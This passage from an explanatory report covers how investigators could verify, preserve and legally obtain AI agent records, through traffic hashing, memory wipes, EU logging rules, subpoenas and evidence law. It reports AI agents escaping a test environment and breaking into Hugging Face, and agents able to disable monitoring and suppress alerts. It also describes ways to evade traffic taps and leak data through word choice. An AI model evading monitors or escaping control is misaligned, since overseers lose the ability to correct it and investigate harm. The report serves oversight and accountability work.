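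| On-site inspection | How many machines there are and how they are connected | Files and memory that still exist |
| Staff testimony | Secret projects or machines that people know about | Whatever people noticed or did themselves |

Taps are the most promising of these methods for verifying a particular action because they record it as it happens and don't depend on anyone noticing it. Testimony complements them best because it can reveal that investigators were monitoring the wrong machines.

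### Trade secrets and tampering

A developer could object that a recorder on its network might leak its models or its customers' data. Under the proposals, only hashes leave the building, and the developer can check every one. But an investigator could still work out a very short text from its hash by hashing every likely text and looking for a match. Cankaya and colleagues therefore recommend sending at least ten tokens together, or hashing many packets at once.

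The device could also put either side at risk if someone had tampered with it before installation. According to *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, researchers have shown how to sabotage a chip during manufacture without visibly changing its layout. The design therefore has each side check the other's devices. This is reasonable in principle, but the paper calls its own account of possible attacks under-developed and asks security experts for help.

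A developer may also smuggle data out in the model's replies. If a rerun is allowed to differ slightly from the original, the developer can encode data by choosing between almost equally likely words. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 GPUs at full capacity could leak about 40 megabits a second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. They propose exact reruns, which would remove that choice. Preventing such leaks matters a great deal for a treaty, but an investigator who already has the recorded traffic for 14:07 can mostly ignore them.

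A hash may fail to match because the developer cheated or because a stray error changed one bit. If investigators treat every mismatch as fraud, they will accuse honest developers, but a dishonest developer can blame the equipment if they excuse them all. Before an incident, investigators and the developer would need to test the system for common faults and agree on how to investigate mismatches that those faults don't explain.

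### Bandwidth and cost

*Network Traffic Hashing*, by Amodo, an engineering company that builds verification equipment, reports that an ordinary server with 32 processor cores could hash traffic on a 400-gigabit connection when packets were 1,500 bytes or longer. The server couldn't keep up with very small packets. Installing one on each of 10,000 or more connections would take up a lot of space, so Amodo expects some plans to need specialised chips.

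The fastest fingerprinting methods tested also depend on a secret key. With at least one of them, a developer that knew the key could construct different data with the same fingerprint, but the developer needs the key to check what the device is sending out. Only one method tested works without a key, and it kept up with the connection only when packets reached 9,000 bytes.

Storage is affordable if the taps cover only customer traffic. For 100,000 GPUs, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a developer would have to store at most about 1,260 petabytes a year, on hard drives costing roughly €22.5 million, or less than 1% of the data centre's cost.

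Internal traffic could be much more expensive to keep. A single 400-gigabit connection at full capacity carries about 1,580 petabytes a year, more than the estimate for all customer traffic. Real connections are often less busy, and a developer could delete most of the data after a few weeks or keep only what it needs to reproduce the data. Even so, an investigator who wants to follow agents inside a data centre can't rely on the 1% figure.

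### Hidden machines

Monitors can tap only the machines they know about. To address this, Shavit proposes monitoring chip supplies, and Baker and colleagues add whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies, with satellite images as a supplement. These methods target large violations. A secret cluster of thousands of chips needs a building, power and staff, so somebody may well notice it, whereas one agent may need only a single server. A developer could comply with a strict treaty and still have plenty of unmonitored capacity to run the agent that caused the harm.

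A hidden connection, such as a wireless link or an extra cable, could also let an agent act without leaving a hash. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) warns that taps must intercept all or almost all communication to be effective.

Another proposal is to make the developer wipe a machine's memory under supervision, so that the developer can't keep hidden programs or results there. Amodo's *Memory Wipes* estimates that this would take about 24 hours for a system built on Nvidia's GB200 chips, mostly because the disks are slow, or about 43 minutes if the disks are excluded. A wipe after an incident would also destroy evidence of what the agent did, so investigators would have to copy the memory first.

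### What exists so far

Researchers have built and tested several of the parts, but nobody appears to have demonstrated the whole system by early December 2026.

| Part | Progress |
|---|---|
| Hashing traffic at 400 gigabits a second | Amodo tested it on one server |
| Recognising training from a GPU's power supply | Gargiulo and Kulp and Kimpson tested it on single GPUs |
| Supervised memory wipes | Amodo ran initial tests on H200 GPUs |
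| Complete recording device for a data centre | Design, with a software simulation running at 39 megabits a second |
| Isolated cluster for inspections | Design |
| Chips that save snapshots for inspectors | Proposal, although many chips can already attest their identity and software |

MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* also tested limits on the bandwidth between chips and found that they affect training and ordinary use differently. Such limits could let a data centre run models while preventing it from training them, but they wouldn't record anything an agent did.

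Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated twenty ways of monitoring or controlling deployed models. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use, but none was adequate against a highly capable state running the model. A company under investigation has fewer resources than a state, but it controls the building and employs the people who know the system best.

A regulator could begin monitoring before equipment exists that could satisfy rival governments, starting with the servers that run a developer's most capable unreleased agents. It could tap the connections between the model, the harness and the most sensitive storage. This would involve far fewer connections than monitoring a whole data centre, and servers like the one Amodo tested might be enough. The regulator would need the legal power to install the taps and to demand the stored data.

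## Legal powers to preserve, obtain and authenticate agent records

Outside monitoring, notaries and custodians help an investigator only if somebody arranged them before the incident, and few operators will arrange them unless a law requires it. An ordinary log helps only if the operator keeps it until the investigator asks for it and then hands it over. If the case goes to trial, a court also has to accept the log as evidence. The European Union has more detailed rules on keeping logs than the United States, where investigators rely mostly on subpoenas, court orders and the rules of evidence.

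### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to build high-risk AI systems that can record events automatically throughout the system's lifetime. The logs should help people notice when a system has become dangerous or has changed substantially, and monitor it in use. The Act specifies what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera to a watchlist. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

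A system counts as high-risk if it is used in certain fields, such as employment, education or access to essential services, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products. The consultancy's agent, which prepares and emails documents, would probably not qualify, so Article 12 would not require any record of the 14:07 email. The Act also exempts most research and testing before a system goes on the market, so the logging rules probably would not have covered OpenAI's tests in July 2026.

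Where the rules apply, providers and deployers must keep the logs. A provider develops the system or sells it under its own name, and a deployer uses it. Article 19, in the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires providers to keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers for logs "under their control", according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Other laws, especially data protection laws, can change the period.

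These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force six days earlier and postponed them. It gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Systems already on the market by those dates can remain exempt until their design changes significantly.

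Those standards are supposed to supply detail that the Act lacks. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international project on logging by AI systems, and prEN 18229-1 is a European project on logging, transparency and human oversight. Zhao reports that standards bodies were still drafting guidance on logging in September 2026. Companies will not have to follow a European standard, but a company that follows one officially recognised under the Act is presumed to comply.

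Articles 12, 19 and 26 do not require logs to be tamper-evident or to be written by anyone other than the operator. Article 15 requires protection against tampering with the system by unauthorised third parties, but the operator is not a third party. Under the IETF draft on agent authorisation, audit records "MUST be tamper-evident", but as Zhao points out, such a draft creates no legal duty.

The Act's wording doesn't require records that a stranger can verify, so a provider could comply with an ordinary database that its own staff can edit. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, an opinion piece by the developer of a logging tool, argues that the Act nonetheless calls for verifiable records, which an investigator would want.

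### What European authorities can demand

Under Article 21, providers must give an authority access to the logs they control if it makes a reasoned request. The EU's general product law also allows market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce product rules, to demand documents and carry out unannounced inspections.

Regulation 2026/1744 gives the European Commission's AI Office similar powers over AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same developer or corporate group. Within specific limits, the AI Office can request information, inspect premises and impose fines. It would supervise an agent that OpenAI sold and ran on an OpenAI model, whereas a national authority would normally supervise a consultancy that built its own agent on another company's model.

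If a national authority asks the AI Office to act, the office has up to four months to say whether it will. An operator that keeps logs for only the six-month minimum could therefore delete them about two months after a reply that took the full four months, or sooner if the complaint came late. When the national authority first contacts the AI Office, it should also ask the operator to preserve the logs.

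Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident, such as a death or major damage to property, normally within 15 days. Before informing the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. But this rule covers what a provider does while investigating, so it may not stop a virtual machine from being wiped automatically as soon as the agent finishes.

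### Incident reports in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of the largest AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from large developers.

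The definition covers loss of control of a model, or theft of its weights, only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without an injury, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so whether OpenAI had to report it would depend largely on that last criterion. A developer could reasonably argue that the break-in did not meet it.

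New York's RAISE Act has a shorter deadline of 72 hours. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after she and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

Both laws deal with reports and published safety plans, and neither sets a minimum period for keeping an agent's transcripts. A report still helps an investigator because it commits the operator to an account before the operator knows what other evidence will appear. Cruise's false written report, for example, led to a criminal charge.

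### The orders over ChatGPT's logs

American courts can also order a company to keep records it would normally delete. *The New York Times* and other publishers sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's logs to find out how often it reproduced their articles. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang of the federal court in Manhattan ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order applied even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it. OpenAI objected, but District Judge Sidney Stein let the order stand in June.

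The order could not recover anything OpenAI had already deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, its versions for businesses and universities, or developers with zero-data-retention agreements. These gaps limit what such an order can do in an investigation of an agent. If the consultancy had rented its model under a zero-retention agreement, the provider might have no copy of the 14:07 request to preserve.

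The two sides later agreed to end the general duty, and it stopped on 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved.

The publishers and OpenAI next disputed how much of this material the publishers could have. The publishers first wanted 120 million conversations, and OpenAI proposed a random sample of 20 million. OpenAI then offered to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations, arguing that more than 99.99% of the sample had nothing to do with the case. On 7 November, Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million after removing identifying details. In December she refused to reconsider, and Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. Both judges thought the limited sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting access gave users enough protection.

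A random sample suited the publishers because they wanted to know how often something happened. It would be nearly useless for finding one agent run, because it contained well under 1% of the tens of billions of conversations OpenAI had kept. An investigator looking into a particular incident should request every record for the relevant account and time.

Removing identifying details also makes a record harder to authenticate, because the edited copy no longer matches a hash of the original. If a case depended on one transcript, the investigator would want an independent expert to compare the edited copy with an original whose hash somebody had recorded earlier.

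### The states' demands after the Hugging Face attack

State attorneys general began asking for OpenAI's records about three weeks after the attack ended. The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent* reports that on 3 August 2026, 15 Republican attorneys general, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, wrote to the company. The *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) asks OpenAI to preserve all potentially relevant documents and data. According to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*, it also warns of sanctions if relevant records are lost and a lawsuit follows. Having received the letter, OpenAI would have difficulty claiming that it had not expected litigation.

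The Alabama Attorney General's Office then used subpoena power, which METR's investigators never had. Its *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), dated 20 August, orders OpenAI to produce all documents about the intrusion and the testing that led to it. The subpoena also covers subjects outside METR's terms, including safety measures and other break-ins, and requires OpenAI to name staff who had raised concerns about testing.

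If a relevant record no longer exists, OpenAI must identify who destroyed it and give the date, method and reason. This requirement should cover the agents' message board from before 6 July, for which METR had to rely on OpenAI's account. OpenAI may withhold only legally privileged material and must list what it withholds.

Whoever compiles the response must swear that the search was complete, that the documents are genuine and that nobody has concealed or falsified any. A false oath can lead to prosecution, so a sworn response is better evidence than the unsworn assurances METR received. But the person swears to completeness only to the best of their "knowledge and belief", so an employee could honestly swear that a log was complete if they didn't know the harness had omitted something.

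Alabama's technical instructions suit office documents better than agent transcripts. OpenAI must supply most documents as page images with searchable text, although databases must keep their original functions. Each file also needs an MD5 hash "created during processing", when someone prepares the files for delivery. The hash can reveal changes made after that point, but not earlier ones, such as a change made in July. MD5 is a poor choice because researchers have known since 2004 how to construct two different files with the same hash. The state would do better to require a modern hash such as SHA-256 and to ask for any hashes OpenAI made at the time of the incident.

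The deadline was 14 September. Two days later, Katherine Robertson, the attorney general's chief counsel, said Alabama "certainly hadn't received everything that we sought" (Knowles, 2026, *Katherine Robertson*). A subpoena gives the state a legal right to the records, but the state may still have to go to court to get them.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September, served a subpoena at the end of that month and sued on 16 November. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* links the investigation to a wider increase in regulators' inquiries, including a reported one by the US Federal Trade Commission.

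The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped their test environment. OpenAI's account of the alert on 27 June supports part of this.

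The complaint also accuses OpenAI of thwarting the investigation by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI did tell Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state therefore obtained an important admission, but not the records needed to check it.

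OpenAI disputes that it has been uncooperative. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab had identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office to share information. The quoted statement does not explain the redactions. The published reports also do little to answer a complaint about access, because OpenAI wrote one itself and controlled the evidence for METR's.

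The complaint states that, by OpenAI's account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face informed it. But in OpenAI's published timeline, its staff found the stolen credentials through an internal alert and then told Hugging Face. The original alert and both companies' copies of their messages should make this dispute easy to resolve, since they would show who knew what first.

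OpenAI's monitoring records may have gaps. Boone reports that the complaint cites an October disclosure by OpenAI that agents deployed inside the company could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. If agents did this during any of the 80 incidents, OpenAI could hand over every file it has and the state would still be missing evidence.

The state wants court orders that would change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The lawsuit also gives the state a new way to obtain records, because each side can demand documents from the other and ask the judge to enforce the demand. No court has tested the allegations yet. If the state wins, a judge could order OpenAI to deposit its agents' logs with an outside party to try to prevent another dispute over evidence.

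### Getting a log admitted in court

A party that offers a record in an American federal court must first authenticate it. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets a fairly low standard, requiring enough evidence for a jury to find that the record is what the party claims. For a computer log, the party can describe the system that produced it and show that the system gives accurate results. Bonta's suit is in a state court, which applies California's own rules of evidence.

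Since December 2017, federal litigants have been able to authenticate electronic records with a written certificate instead of calling a technical witness. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic system and requires a qualified person to certify that the system produces accurate results. Rule 902(14) covers copies of electronic data, for which the qualified person usually certifies that the copy's hash matches the original's. The other side must receive notice and a fair chance to challenge the certificate.

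Suppose a technician copies the consultancy's three-entry log a month after the leak and certifies that the hashes match.

| Statement about the log | Does the certificate prove it? |
|---|---|
| The court has an exact copy of the file the technician found | Yes |
| Nobody changed the file during the preceding month | No, that would take an earlier hash held by an outsider |
| The harness recorded every email | No |
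| The three entries are true | No |

The committee that drafted the rule also wrote in its official note that a certificate establishes only that an item is authentic, and that the other side can still object on other grounds.

The most common of these is hearsay, the rule against using a statement made outside court to prove that its contents are true. The rule will rarely prevent the regulator from using the consultancy's log against the consultancy, because a party's own statements are generally admissible against that party. If the consultancy offers the log in its own defence, it may argue that the entries are not hearsay because no person made them, or rely on the exception for regular business records.

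Rule 803(7) could help the consultancy even more. It lets a party use the absence of an entry as evidence that something did not happen, if the party regularly recorded events of that kind. The consultancy could offer its log as evidence that the agent never sent the email. The regulator can prevent this by showing that the log is untrustworthy, for instance because the harness loses tool calls, as SWE-agent did in the *Hearsay* experiment. If the judge admits the log anyway, an expert could explain Zhao's proof to the jury.

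### The proposed rule on machine-generated evidence

A proposed Rule 707 would affect AI analysis of logs more than the logs themselves. It would apply when a party offers, without an expert witness, machine output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. The party would have to meet the standard for human experts, which requires sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied. The rule would exempt the output of simple scientific instruments.

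An AI system's conclusion that 700 agents joined an attack is probably an expert opinion, unlike a log entry that reads "14:07 sent email". If a state offered such a count in federal court, it would have to show that the system had read the transcripts reliably. That requirement would be a useful safeguard, since METR found mistakes in its own AI readers' work.

The federal judiciary published the proposal in August 2025 and accepted comments until 16 February 2026. Under the normal timetable for rule changes, it could not take effect before 1 December 2027. Until then, judges have to apply the existing rules to AI analysis.

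### Penalties for lost records

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers electronic information that a party should have preserved for a lawsuit but lost because it did not take reasonable steps. The duty to preserve begins when the party can reasonably expect litigation. If other evidence can replace what is missing, the rule provides no penalty. Otherwise, a judge who finds that the loss harmed the other side can order measures to repair the harm. The judge can tell the jury to assume that the information was unfavourable to the party that lost it, or decide the case against that party, only if the party intended to deprive the other side of the information.

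If the client sued the consultancy in federal court, the outcome would depend on how the record had disappeared.

| What happened to the record of the email | Likely result under Rule 37(e) |
|---|---|
| Routine deletion removed it before anyone expected a lawsuit | No penalty |
| Routine deletion removed it after the complaint, but the mail provider has a full copy | No penalty, since the copy replaces it |
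| Routine deletion removed it after the complaint, and no copy exists | Measures to repair the harm |
| An employee deleted it to hide the leak, and no copy exists | Possibly an instruction to assume the worst, or judgment for the client |
| The harness never recorded it | No penalty, because nothing was lost |

The last row shows a serious weakness in this rule. An operator risks losing the case if it deletes its log of a damaging action, but it breaks no duty under this rule if it never logged the action. Only a separate law that requires logging can fix this, and the EU's applies to a limited set of systems from December 2027.

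Intent is also hard to prove, as the plaintiffs in the Tesla case found. An investigator who has a hash of the missing file from a source outside the operator can at least prove that the file existed.

### Privacy and the case for deleting logs

Keeping every transcript for years would make investigations easier, but it would harm people who have done nothing wrong. An agent's log may contain a customer's medical details, a colleague's private messages or, in the consultancy's case, a confidential takeover bid. Many of the people whose information is logged never agreed to deal with an agent, and a large archive of it attracts thieves.

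Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company may keep personal data only as long as it needs them for a stated purpose, and people can often demand deletion. The regulation makes exceptions for legal duties and legal claims. A company can therefore keep the records of a disputed agent run, but the mere possibility of a future dispute is a weak justification for keeping everyone's data indefinitely.

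For more than four months, the court order to preserve ChatGPT's logs required OpenAI to keep conversations that people had deliberately deleted, although most had no connection with the publishers. The publishers had a legitimate need, since OpenAI was deleting the only records of ChatGPT's answers. But an order that broad is hard to justify for an agent incident when the investigator already knows the account and the approximate time.

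Some complaints reach investigators late. The plaintiffs in the Tesla case recovered the crash data more than five years after the collision, and a client may not learn of a leaked bid until a deal collapses. With a six-month limit, an operator could lawfully have deleted the transcript by then. Keeping only the transcript's hash for longer would protect privacy, but investigators could not recover the transcript from it.

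A sensible compromise would be for operators to delete full transcripts after six months or a year, unless someone had reported an incident, and to keep a short record of consequential actions for several years. For an email, that record might contain the time, the recipient, the attachment's hash and the approval. It would contain some personal data, but far less than the full transcript. Years later, the client could still establish that the agent had sent the bid to the rival, even if nobody could find out why.
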